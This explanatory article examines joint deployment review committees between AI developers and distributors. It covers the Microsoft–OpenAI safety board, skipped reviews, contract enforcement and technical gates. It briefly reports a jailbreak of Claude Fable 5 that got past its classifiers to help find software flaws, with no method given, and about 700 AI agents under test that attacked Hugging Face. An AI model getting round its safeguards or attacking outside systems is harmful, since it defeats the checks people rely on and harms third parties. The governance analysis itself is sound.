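# Joint deployment review bodies between AI developers and their commercial partners

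## AI developers, their distributors and the case for joint review

A joint deployment review body is a committee that two companies create by contract to decide whether, when and in what form an AI model may be deployed. Deployment covers any release to people outside the team that built the model, including limited tests on real users. The developer trains the model and owns or controls it, while the distributor offers it to its own customers. Both companies send members to the committee, and the contract determines how far the committee's decisions bind them. The best-documented example is the Deployment Safety Board of Microsoft and OpenAI.

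A joint review body would have little to do if developers reached all their users directly. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, with 48% coming through cloud companies' marketplaces, up from 11% in 2023, according to its stock-market filing (reported in EconoTimes, *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option*, 2026). When another company distributes a model, that company and the developer each control some of the means of keeping it safe, and neither can give the other orders.

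### Two routes to the user

Cloud companies rent out computers and software over the internet. The three largest, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, also resell AI models through catalogues, such as Amazon's Bedrock and Microsoft's Foundry. A business picks a model, so it knows which one it is buying, and connects its own software to it. The software sends the model text (the prompt) and gets text back, and the charge appears on the business's usual cloud bill. Much of the benefit over buying from the developer is that the business avoids repeating paperwork, because the cloud company has already passed the business's legal and security checks.

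A distributor can also build the model into its own product. Microsoft built its AI business this way on OpenAI's GPT models (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*). In 2026 it added Anthropic to the companies that process data for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office software, according to Redress Compliance's *Why Microsoft's AI Terms Deserve Scrutiny in 2026*. Smaller firms do the same. Cognition sells autonomous software engineers that can run on Claude, and Rogo offers Claude to financial institutions. People who use such a product may not know whose model is answering them. The distributor writes the model's standing instructions, chooses the data and tools it can reach, and picks the users.

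The routes can also combine. A software firm may rent a model from a cloud platform and build it into a product, which puts two distributors between the developer and the end user.

### Today's main arrangements

Microsoft has put $13 billion into OpenAI and for several years was its exclusive cloud provider. It also had exclusive access to OpenAI's models, which was to last until OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined milestone that an expert panel would have had to confirm.

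Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote these terms on 27 April 2026. According to OpenAI (2026), Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI may sell all its products on any cloud, though new products still launch first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot support what they need and chooses not to. Microsoft stops paying OpenAI a share of revenue. OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft a share until 2030, at the same percentage as before and up to a total cap, regardless of its technological progress.

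In February 2026, Amazon and OpenAI announced that AWS would be the only outside cloud to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing teams of AI agents. OpenAI's models now also run on Amazon's Bedrock platform, under monitoring rules that AWS sets out in *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. A committee made up only of Microsoft and OpenAI can bind OpenAI on every cloud, if the contract is drafted that widely, but it cannot control how Amazon monitors people who use the same models on Bedrock.

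Anthropic sells Claude through the three big cloud providers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In April 2026 it counted more than 100,000 customers running Claude on Amazon's Bedrock alone. Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by the end of June, Google has an option to buy up to $10 billion of Anthropic's shares when Anthropic lists, and Anthropic has promised to spend heavily on its suppliers' clouds. As EconoTimes points out, Anthropic's filing also names all three companies as competitors. A distributor on a review committee would therefore often be judging a rival's launch.

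### Who controls which safeguard

The developer controls training, including what the model learns, which requests it learns to refuse, and what tests to run before anyone else sees it. Training produces a very large set of numbers called weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model.

Most of the other safeguards are part of running the model. Filters, often smaller AI systems called classifiers, scan prompts and answers and block the dangerous ones. User monitoring looks for patterns of abuse over time. Customers may also fine-tune a model by training it further on their own examples, which can change how it behaves, so somebody has to check the result. The deal determines who does these jobs, and the arrangement can differ between two models in the same catalogue.

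| | OpenAI's models on Azure | Claude on Amazon Bedrock | Claude in Microsoft Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains the model | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Runs the model | Microsoft | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Holds stored prompts and answers | Microsoft | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Reviews flagged use | Microsoft | Amazon | Anthropic |

For OpenAI's models on Azure, Microsoft filters prompts and answers in real time. When its monitoring system detects signs of abuse, it may select a sample for review, first by AI and then, if necessary, by Microsoft employees. OpenAI does not see this traffic, so it can train a model to refuse a request but cannot see what happens when a customer tries to get past the refusal. Microsoft also tests fine-tuned models for harmful answers, records each one as deployable or not deployable, and decides which customers may use altered filters or monitoring.

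Amazon's arrangement has the same structure. AWS explains in *Data protection* that the developer delivers its model and Amazon copies the software into accounts that only Amazon's staff can access.

With Claude in Foundry, the distributor is the party with less information. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, the customer pays through Azure, but Anthropic operates the service, even on Microsoft's computers, and its safety systems flag content for Anthropic to review. The strongest models, the Fable and Mythos lines, run only on Anthropic's infrastructure. Microsoft tells customers that it has evaluated the models it sells directly but not Anthropic's.

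The developer and the distributor share control over launch dates in every version. The developer decides when a model is finished, and the distributor decides when to make it available to its customers. Withdrawing it can require both of them to act, as Anthropic and Amazon found in June 2026.

### Claude Fable 5 on Amazon's cloud

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale with strong safeguards and limited Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a few approved partners.

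Anthropic released Fable 5 on the condition that all prompts and answers be stored for 30 days. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that serious misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, so a filter that judges each request separately and keeps no record will miss the pattern. This reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but on Bedrock the condition broke a promise. Until then, AI developers had never seen what Bedrock's customers typed. Now anyone who wanted Fable 5 had to agree to send prompts and answers to Anthropic, where staff might read some of them. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that a German user called this a deal breaker and that a customer with health data asked whether it would need a new legal agreement with Anthropic.

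Amazon has since taken over the monitoring. AWS now stores Fable traffic for up to 30 days, may have its own staff review what the classifiers flag, and passes none of it to Anthropic. Anthropic sets the rule, which its *Covered Models* policy applies to its strongest models on every cloud, and Amazon carries it out. This gives Anthropic monitoring it could not otherwise have had on Bedrock, but it must rely on Amazon to notice problems.

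The other problem that month was a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon found one within days of the launch and promptly told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about another matter, and that they referred him to the Treasury secretary. The next day the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Reuters reported that Anthropic asked AWS to revoke access on Bedrock. When the government lifted its controls on 30 June, Anthropic said Fable 5 would return to its own products the next day, but it could promise only to restore the model on the three clouds as quickly as possible.

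Amazon's researchers had documented the jailbreak as a way to get information that an attacker could use, but Anthropic thought it was minor. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that much weaker models could find the same software flaws, and that every model it tried, down to its small Haiku 4.5, could write the one piece of attack code in question. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms on ordinary programming.

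This is a good argument for joint review, within limits. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch. Amazon's researchers still found something that led to a new classifier, which they could not have trained themselves. Anthropic also acknowledged that the industry had no agreed scale for the severity of a jailbreak, and it began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google only after the event. A committee with a few weeks' access to the model might have found the problem earlier, or at least agreed on how much it mattered, but it could not have bound the Commerce Department.

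### Why the contract cannot simply list the rules

The obvious alternative to a committee is for the developer and the distributor to list every test a model must pass, then release any model that passes them all.

Suppose two companies had tried this in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A careful lawyer might have listed tests for abusive language, leaked personal data and invented facts, which were the known faults of models at the time. In June 2026, the argument was over whether a user could prompt a model past its classifiers and have it find weaknesses in software, and how much that added to what weaker models could already do. No contract signed in 2021 could have contained that test, because models were then nearly useless for such work and nobody could have said where to set the pass mark.

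Economists call this an incomplete contract because it cannot state in advance what each side must do in every future situation. All long contracts are incomplete to some degree, but AI contracts are especially so because they run for years while the product changes every few months. Microsoft's licence lasts until 2032. Anthropic lists releases of Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 in August and Fable 5.2 in November.

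Companies can deal with the gap by writing a broad standard into the contract, such as a duty to release only models that are reasonably safe, but this postpones the dispute over what is reasonable, perhaps until it reaches a judge who has never tested a model. They can also amend the contract when something new turns up, as Microsoft and OpenAI did in late 2025 and again in April 2026. But both sides must agree to an amendment, and that could take longer than the three days between Fable 5's launch and its withdrawal.

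A developer and its distributor can instead agree on how they will make decisions. Without knowing what a 2026 model could do, a contract signed in 2021 could have stated who sits on a review committee, what the developer must show it and how long before launch, whether the launch is delayed while the committee deliberates, and who decides if the members cannot agree. A scale for scoring jailbreaks can help the committee. The scale Anthropic proposed scores a jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use and how easily others could obtain it. It does not replace the committee, because two companies can still score the same jailbreak differently.

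The drawback of a procedure is that neither side knows at signing what it will get. A developer may fear that a distributor with competing models will find safety reasons to delay a launch, while the distributor may fear that the developer will treat the committee as a formality. The outcome then depends on the committee's voting rules, deadline and tie-break.

### Why drug companies are the comparison

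Pharmaceutical companies have worked under contracts like this for decades. In a typical drug alliance, a small company has invented a promising compound but cannot afford the large trials or worldwide sales force it needs. A large company pays for much of both and receives rights to sell the drug. The two companies stay independent, and staff from each sit on a joint steering committee that oversees the work.

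A drug's dangers are uncertain when the partners sign their agreement. The drug may have been tested only in animals or a few dozen patients, and a rare side effect may not appear until many thousands of people have taken it. The partners cannot specify in advance how they will respond to an injury nobody has yet seen, so they specify who will decide.

American securities rules require listed companies to file contracts that are material to their business, and a small drug company's deal with its large partner usually qualifies. Hundreds of these agreements are therefore public, some with the prices redacted. AI has no comparable public record. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists financing agreements, a chip lease, two office leases and many other documents among the 33 exhibits to Anthropic's filing, but no contract for reselling Claude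 on a cloud platform. Large parts of the commercial agreements that were filed are redacted.

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the pairing of a small inventor with a large seller fits OpenAI and Microsoft in 2021 better than it fits Anthropic and its distributors now. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in 2026, though it still has reason to keep the cloud providers satisfied because it earns almost half its revenue through their marketplaces. Second, a drug takes years to reach the market and must get past a regulator, so a steering committee that meets every three months can keep up with it. AI models come out faster, and a committee on that schedule would have met about twice between the first Fable model and the third.

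## The Microsoft–OpenAI Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI set up the processes for their joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. Microsoft described them in 2023, in a few paragraphs of a paper for the British government. Most other information comes from journalists and from witnesses in a lawsuit that the jury decided on a different question. OpenAI's board of directors, which could dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, also appears in these accounts. This section calls the joint body "the safety board" and the members of OpenAI's board "the directors."

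### How the review was meant to work

In 2023 the British government asked AI companies about their safety policies before a summit on AI safety. Microsoft (2023) replied that it and OpenAI had together defined "capability thresholds", levels of ability at which a model needs a review. A model that crosses a threshold goes to the safety board before its first release or its "downstream deployment", which would include a distributor building it into a product. Microsoft did not say where the thresholds lie.

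Teams from both companies write up how they looked for risks, measured them and tried to reduce them. When they think it appropriate, they add the results of outside evaluations and of adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave. The safety board then reviews the model, which includes "capability discovery", or finding out what the model can do. This is a sensible job for a joint body because a company with different products may think to test for abilities the developer hasn't considered.

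Microsoft then carries out a second review, of the model inside a finished product. Microsoft released Bing Chat, the chatbot in its search engine, in stages. It also filtered the answers, gave the model standing instructions, linked answers to their sources and limited conversation length. A committee that sees only the bare model cannot judge whether such measures work. But because Microsoft runs this second review alone, the safety board may have been OpenAI's only formal chance to object to how Microsoft used a model.

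Microsoft reported that the two companies had used the joint review on several frontier models (the most capable of their time), including GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. It did not report what the safety board decided about any of them, whether the board had ever delayed a launch, or whether a model must wait for its approval. The description therefore leaves unclear whether the board can block a release or only give advice. Microsoft also said the process began "well ahead of regulation or external commitments" that would have required it. The companies deserve credit for starting early, but this also means that no regulator could enforce the review if one of them ignored it.

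### The 2022 test in India

In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 on real users of its Bing search engine in India without the safety board's clearance. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described the test in The New Yorker in April 2026, drawing on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. According to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), they found that OpenAI had advised against the test but Microsoft went ahead. The Wall Street Journal had earlier reported the lack of clearance in its account of Altman's brief dismissal in November 2023, according to a summary by Windows Central.

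Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw initially told The New York Times that the tests in India had not involved GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they had. Madhyamam Online, a secondhand source for the date, places the confirmation after the New Yorker article, but it may have come earlier. Even if the denial was an honest mistake, it suggests that Microsoft had no ready record of which model it had tested on the public. Microsoft's 2023 paper does not clarify this, since its account of testing Bing Chat before a limited preview mentions the experts but not the Indian users.

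The sources also disagree about who at OpenAI knew. Madhyamam Online reports both that OpenAI advised against the test and that nobody told OpenAI's leadership about it at the time. These could both be true if the advice came from staff below the leadership, or if Microsoft heard the advice and then ran the test without telling OpenAI. The sources agree more about the directors. Tasha McCauley, one of the independent directors, heard about the test informally after a directors' meeting, and Windows Central adds that an employee told her. Altman had attended the meeting but had not mentioned the test. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Keach Hagey's book on OpenAI, lists this among the things he failed to tell the directors, which assumes that he knew. None of these accounts establishes when he found out.

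Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of putting a chatbot based on unreleased GPT-4 into Bing. It is also unclear whether this was the advice that Microsoft rejected before the Indian test or a separate warning about the public launch of Bing Chat. In either case, Microsoft seems to have treated OpenAI's objection as advisory.

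Microsoft would have had only a weak argument that a trial in a search engine was neither a "first release" nor a "downstream deployment" and so needed no review, although the wording leaves some room for it. Business Today (2025) describes the test as the first time anyone had deployed GPT-4 outside OpenAI's controlled environment. If a model's first use by the public does not count as a release, a company can avoid review by calling its launches tests.

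Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified about the lapse in May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to TechCrunch, she thought that the model itself posed no great risk but that the precedent mattered. Her reasoning holds up well. A company that skips a review because it believes the model is safe has assumed what the review is meant to establish. It will probably be right about most models, but it will also be in the habit of skipping reviews when it is wrong. GPT-4 could do little damage through a search engine in 2022, but taking the same shortcut with a model like Mythos 5, which is good at breaking into software, would be much more dangerous.

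Small tests could reasonably get a quick review, because search companies run live tests constantly and a committee that treated each one as a major launch would give engineers a reason to work around it. That does not excuse Microsoft for overriding a partner that had advised against this test. The researcher Jacob Hilton told The New Yorker that the matter was "kind of completely ignored".

### The disputed approvals

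A separate dispute concerns what Altman told the directors about the safety board's decisions. In the winter of 2022, he told them that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, another director, asked for the approval documents and learned that it had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* also describes this discrepancy.

This is the best public evidence that the safety board reviewed features in earnest. It apparently considered them one at a time and did not approve them all. But the other two features may have failed the review, been awaiting a decision or never reached the safety board, and it is unclear whether OpenAI released either without approval. A director who asked for the documents could still find out that the chief executive's summary was wrong. If the safety board had sent its decisions directly to the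 directors, Toner would not have needed to ask.

The second dispute about approvals dates from 2023 and concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass a safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether he was telling the truth. Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*, citing Business Insider, reports that McCauley accused Altman of misleading others about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review before launch. Murati and McCauley were probably describing the same episode.

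Both reports call the review or the board "internal", so they may mean a committee of OpenAI's own rather than the joint body. If so, the episode reveals nothing about what OpenAI owed Microsoft. If they mean the joint body, the developer also had a way to avoid its review. Microsoft skipped the review in India by going ahead without clearance, while an OpenAI executive needed only to persuade colleagues that no review was required. Whoever decides whether a model needs review can therefore be as powerful as the people who carry it out. The public description does not identify who makes that decision.

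### What the trial settled

Musk, an early backer of OpenAI who now runs a competing AI company, accused Altman and OpenAI of abandoning the charity's mission to enrich insiders. Microsoft was also a defendant. Musk's lawyers used the safety reviews mainly as evidence about Altman's honesty. The witnesses spoke under oath, which makes their accounts more valuable than anonymous quotations, but Musk's side chose most of them to support its case. McCauley and Toner had also voted to dismiss Altman, so they had a reason to defend that decision.

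Campbell's testimony is harder to discount because she told the court that Musk's company probably took a worse approach to safety than OpenAI, and that she had supported Altman's return in 2023 for fear that OpenAI would otherwise fall apart and be absorbed by Microsoft. Toner testified that the directors had worried mainly about Altman's leadership and his dealings with investors, and less about the safety of ChatGPT. Business Today may be right that the Indian test strengthened the directors' resolve to remove him, but the test was one grievance among several.

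David Schizer, a Columbia law professor whom Musk's lawyers paid $1,500 an hour as an expert on nonprofits, took Campbell's point about precedent further. Piedmont Exedra reports that a lawyer for Musk asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer replied that directors could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His answer concerns directors' duties and is not evidence that the assumed facts were true.

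Toner also gave a rare opinion on the quality of the reviews. She compared building AI models to alchemy and explained that there is no clear-cut way to test them for safety. She thought the methods of OpenAI's safety board had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. Without a clear-cut test, a committee can follow its procedure and still miss a danger. Skipping the procedure is also harder to defend, because nobody can be confident that a model is safe without examining it.

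The jury rejected Musk's $150 billion claim in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). In closing arguments, one of OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had waited too long to sue. The jurors unanimously agreed and decided the case on the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for bringing a claim (Feedbagel, *Elon Musk's combative cross-examination undermines his court testimony*). The trial therefore produced no ruling on whether Microsoft broke an obligation in India, whether Altman misreported the approvals or what powers the safety board had.

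### The rules that remain unknown

Put together, Microsoft's description and the later accounts reveal a fair amount about how a review starts and very little about how it ends.

| | Public | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Processes date from 2021 | Which contract or policy created them, and in what terms |
| Members | Both companies take part | Names, numbers and who chairs |
| Trigger | Jointly defined capability thresholds | The thresholds, and who decides that a model has crossed one |
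| Evidence | Written records by teams from both companies | What the records contained for any model |
| Voting | Reportedly approved one of three GPT-4 enhancements | Whether approval takes a majority, unanimity or one vote per company |
| Deadlock | Nothing | Who breaks a tie, and whether the model waits in the meantime |
| Sanctions | No known penalty for the Indian test | Whether the contract provides for any |

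The gaps on voting and deadlock are the most serious. If the two companies have equal votes and disagree about a launch, the more cautious one prevails when a launch needs the board's approval, and the less cautious one prevails when a launch can proceed unless the board forbids it. The Indian test looks like the second case, since OpenAI opposed it and Microsoft went ahead anyway, but nobody outside the companies can tell whether the rules allowed this or Microsoft broke them. The next section covers legal forms that would make the answer clear.

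Microsoft has a senior committee, the Responsible AI Council, that could have dealt with a dispute. The company's president, Brad Smith, and chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, chair the council, which exists to address difficult questions about AI. But Microsoft's paper describes it as part of the company's own governance and does not connect it to the safety board. OpenAI would also have had little reason to accept a ruling from its partner's executives.

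It is unclear whether the safety board still operates. Microsoft wrote about it in the present tense in October 2023 and expected the process "to evolve over time". Witnesses at the trial testified in 2026, but mostly about 2022 and 2023. The companies have since rewritten their partnership twice, and the main terms OpenAI announced in April 2026 concern licences, cloud services and payments.

The safety board may have survived, since Microsoft still runs OpenAI's models for its own customers and needs some way to check them. But the companies designed the board while their partnership was exclusive. Now that OpenAI also sells through Amazon, a Microsoft veto over any OpenAI release could delay a product that a competitor sells. OpenAI and Amazon would both have good reason to resist that. If the board has survived, its remit has probably narrowed.

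### How the review failed

Microsoft could skip the review because it had access to the model and owned the search engine, and no technical barrier seems to have prevented it from testing the two together. The process depended on Microsoft submitting its own plans for approval, including plans that it knew OpenAI disliked. OpenAI could have guarded against this by withholding a working copy of the model until the safety board cleared it, though that would have been awkward with a partner that supplied its computers.

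The directors were the people at OpenAI with the authority to confront Microsoft or discipline Altman, but they had no dependable source of information. One of them learned of the test by chance. The problem extended beyond the joint review. Toner testified that the directors had found out about the launch of ChatGPT from social media, according to the Daily Journal. A safety board that reported only to management would not have kept them better informed, because the same managers decided what to pass on. Microsoft would have had to notify the directors itself to be sure that the news reached them.

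No penalty for the test is publicly known. The companies may have settled the matter in private, but the partnership did not visibly suffer, and Microsoft invested another $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023. OpenAI needed the money and computing power, so carrying out threats such as cutting off the model or ending the partnership would have hurt it at least as much as Microsoft. Those steps would also have been disproportionate to a test that even a critic like Campbell did not consider very dangerous. Without a smaller penalty agreed in advance, OpenAI had little practical choice but to leave the test unpunished.

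## What makes a committee's decision binding

A contract can give a review committee anything from a right to comment to control over whether a model runs. The table shows five levels of authority, with wording a lawyer might use for each. In each case, the distributor wants to deploy the developer's model.

| Strength | Possible wording | What breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The committee may comment on any planned deployment. | Nothing |
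| Duty to consult | The distributor will submit each plan and wait ten working days for comments. | Deploying without submitting a plan, or before the ten days are up |
| Promise | The distributor will not deploy a model without the committee's approval. | Deploying without approval |
| Licence condition | The distributor may copy and run the model for a deployment, provided that the committee has approved it. | Deploying without approval, which also falls outside the licence |
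| Technical gate | The developer will release the weights, or the key that unlocks them, once the committee approves. | Getting round the lock |

A duty to consult gives the committee time and information, but the distributor makes the decision. It can submit its plan, hear the objections and deploy anyway without breaching the contract. The duty is still useful because it leaves a written record, and a manager may hesitate to overrule a written warning. A promise to follow the committee's decision gives the committee the power to decide. A licence condition forbids the same conduct, but may let the developer sue for infringement as well as breach of contract. A technical gate blocks deployment without the committee's approval, so the developer doesn't need to sue as long as the gate works.

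OpenAI signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) so that the state would not object to its restructuring. The memorandum requires a contract giving a safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit parent an "effective approval right" over the for-profit company's safety decisions. The committee can halt a release even when the model is within the company's risk thresholds. The parent also appoints and can remove the for-profit's directors, and the Attorney General can take a dispute over the memorandum to court. A developer and its distributor cannot dismiss each other's directors, so they depend much more on the wording of their contract and on what a court will do about a breach.

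### Promises and licence conditions

A licence is permission to do something the owner could otherwise forbid, such as copying a program. An owner who grants a non-exclusive licence can normally sue the user only for breach of contract. But if the user goes beyond the permission, the owner can sue for copyright infringement. American courts therefore distinguish promises, which they call covenants, from conditions, which limit the permission.

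The leading case on the wording is the Federal Circuit's *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). Robert Jacobsen, who ran a group that gave away software for model railways, accused a competitor of copying the group's files without naming the authors or marking the changes, both of which the licence required. The trial judge treated these requirements as promises and refused to order the competitor to stop. The appeals court disagreed, because the licence permitted copying "provided that" the user met the requirements, and under California law those words usually create a condition. It added that damages for breaking such terms are speculative, so the terms might be meaningless unless a judge could order compliance. Safety reviews raise the same problem, since a developer may be unable to prove that a skipped review cost it any money.

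Two years later another appeals court limited the idea in *MDY v. Blizzard*, which appears alongside *Jacobsen* in Google's *Contract and Copyright Remedies Available under Open Source Licenses*. MDY sold a program that automatically played the early levels of World of Warcraft. The game's terms banned such programs, but the court held that players who used one had only broken a promise, because nothing in the terms made the licence depend on obeying the ban. The court also required the condition to relate to the rights that copyright gives an owner, such as control over copying. It borrowed an example from an earlier case, in which someone may make one copy of a book but may not read the last ten pages. Making a hundred copies infringes copyright, while reading the last pages only breaks the contract.

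A licence condition on AI deployment should therefore restrict copying. Serving a model to the public usually means loading it onto more servers, so a licence can permit those copies only for approved deployments. A small test is harder to cover because it may use a copy that the distributor lawfully made for its own evaluation. The test changes only who types the prompts, which a judge could compare to reading the last ten pages of a lawfully copied book. Licence conditions are weakest against small unapproved tests, which are also the easiest deployments to run unnoticed.

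Careless drafting weakens a condition further. The court in *MDY* applied Delaware law, which disfavours conditions because they can make people forfeit their rights. New York law presumes that a term is a promise, according to Brooks Pierce's *Federal Circuit Says "Open Source" Licenses Are Enforceable Under Copyright Law*. In *Sun Microsystems v. Microsoft*, a judge ruled that Microsoft had merely promised to keep its software compatible with Sun's. The licence did not depend on compatibility, and the agreement gave Microsoft a chance to correct a breach. The approval requirement should therefore go in the sentence that grants the licence, and any general right to correct breaches should not apply to it.

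### Whether anyone owns the weights

These cases concerned programs that people had written. Training produces a model's weights automatically, and American copyright law protects only works by human authors. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argued that weights probably fail this test, and that even if they passed, a court could treat them as a functional tool that copyright does not cover. No American court had directly ruled on the question by mid-2026, according to Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide by the law firm Sidley Austin. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) also found no settled precedent and called protection unlikely.

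If copyright does not protect the model's weights, a distributor that deploys without approval exceeds its licence but does not infringe copyright. A contractual promise may also be unenforceable, as Henderson and Lemley warned that some courts refuse to enforce contracts that forbid copying material that copyright does not protect. Tying approval to copying therefore helps if the weights are protected but may hurt if they are not. It is probably safest to write the rule both as a condition on copying and as a separate promise not to let outsiders use an unapproved model.

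Henderson and Lemley wrote mainly about standard terms that developers impose on the public, and found that no developer had yet sued for damages or an injunction to enforce its rules on responsible use. Two large companies that negotiate a contract with their own lawyers are in a stronger position than a developer suing a stranger who downloaded its model. They can also rely on trade secret law, which protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. If the contract allows a distributor to use secret weights only for approved purposes, any other use may be misappropriation. This protection lasts only while the weights stay secret, so it does little for a model that anyone can download.

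Copyright may protect the code that runs the model even if it does not protect the weights, provided that people wrote the code. A licence could cover both together, although code written wholly by an AI would raise the authorship problem again.

OpenAI announced in October 2025 that Microsoft's rights would extend to models built after artificial general intelligence, "with appropriate safety guardrails". The wording of Microsoft's licence is not public. Microsoft could lose its permission by ignoring the guardrails if they are a condition of the licence, but if they are a promise, it would keep the permission and owe damages.

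### Damages, injunctions and agreed sums

Contract damages put the injured company where it would have been if the other had kept the agreement. If an unapproved test harms nobody, the developer may have lost almost nothing. American courts do not add punitive damages for a breach of contract unless the breach is also a separate civil wrong.

Copyright offers a little more. An owner who registered the work in time can claim up to $30,000 per work without proving a loss, or up to $150,000 per work if the infringement was deliberate. Anthropic's settlement with book authors reached about $1.5 billion partly because the case involved so many books, but a model would probably count as one work, and a large distributor would hardly notice $150,000. The developer could instead claim the distributor's profits from the infringement, but a short test may not have produced any.

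An injunction, a court order to stop, is more useful. To get one, the developer must show that it is likely to win and that money could not repair the harm. The judge also weighs the hardship to each side and the public interest. When the Federal Circuit decided *Jacobsen*, courts in California still presumed irreparable harm in copyright cases, although the Federal Circuit noted growing doubt about the presumption. Chambers reports that it no longer applies, which removes one of the main advantages of a licence condition. The companies can state in their contract that an unapproved deployment causes irreparable harm. This may persuade a judge, but not every court will treat it as conclusive.

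The companies can also agree in advance on a sum owed for each unapproved deployment. American courts generally enforce such a term if the sum was a reasonable forecast of a loss that would be hard to prove, but not if it is a penalty. This limits how well the sum can deter. Suppose that launching early is worth $2 million to a distributor, and that the developer has a one-in-four chance of finding out. The agreed sum must exceed $8 million to make the launch unprofitable on average. If better records raise the chance to four in five, anything above $2.5 million is enough, and the developer can defend a sum near that figure more easily in court. Spending money on detection is therefore likely to achieve more than setting a very large sum in the contract.

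Even if the contract sets a suitable sum for damages, the money goes to a company rather than to the people harmed. If a user is injured by following dangerous medical advice from an unapproved model, the developer collects the damages. The user did not sign the contract and normally cannot sue under it. Some harms are also too large for either company to pay for.

Public authorities can sue on behalf of outsiders, but they too act after the harm. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. California sued OpenAI four months later. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants court orders, the surrender of any profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. Even if the court counted every agent as a separate violation, the penalty would be about $1.75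 million per defendant. The court orders could matter more because they could change how OpenAI runs its tests.

### Technical gates

A gate avoids most of these problems by stopping the deployment before it starts. In the simplest version, the developer runs the model itself, as Anthropic does for Claude in Microsoft Foundry. If the distributor runs the model, the developer can deliver encrypted weights and send the key after the committee approves. The key should work only on the servers named in the approval. Otherwise, a distributor with a key for internal evaluation could connect the decrypted model to its public product.

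The developer must also decide whether it needs to be able to stop a deployment after approving it. Newsday (2026) reported that Anthropic told an appeals court in April 2026 that it could not manipulate Claude once the model was running in the Pentagon's classified networks. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company also said that it had no view of how the military used the model and no "kill switch". A developer that hands over unlocked weights on those terms cannot recall that model, though it can still withhold the next one.

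A key that expires every month would give the developer more control, but customers have reason to object. After the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation meant to protect national security systems from sabotage, Anthropic cited its lack of control as evidence that it posed no such danger. A hospital or bank might also worry about a supplier being able to switch off its software. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* notes that replacing a model on a classified network takes minutes, while retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer. The Pentagon allowed six months for the change. Companies should therefore put their strongest check before the first release, when no customer yet depends on the model.

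The law gives gates some support, but a developer should not rely on it to make up for weak ones. A company that sold a program for World of Warcraft players mostly won its appeal, but it remained liable for helping them get past the software that Blizzard used to detect cheating. American law forbids trafficking in tools that defeat such controls, but as Proskauer (2011) explains, that ban protects access to copyrighted works. If copyright does not cover a model's weights, breaking the encryption around them may not violate the ban, though it could still breach the contract or violate trade secret law.

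### What needs approval and who must ask

An approval rule binds only the deployments it covers. The first public release clearly needs approval, and so does a limited test on real users, such as Microsoft's in India. The contract should not exempt tests below a certain number of users, because product teams would then keep their tests just under that number.

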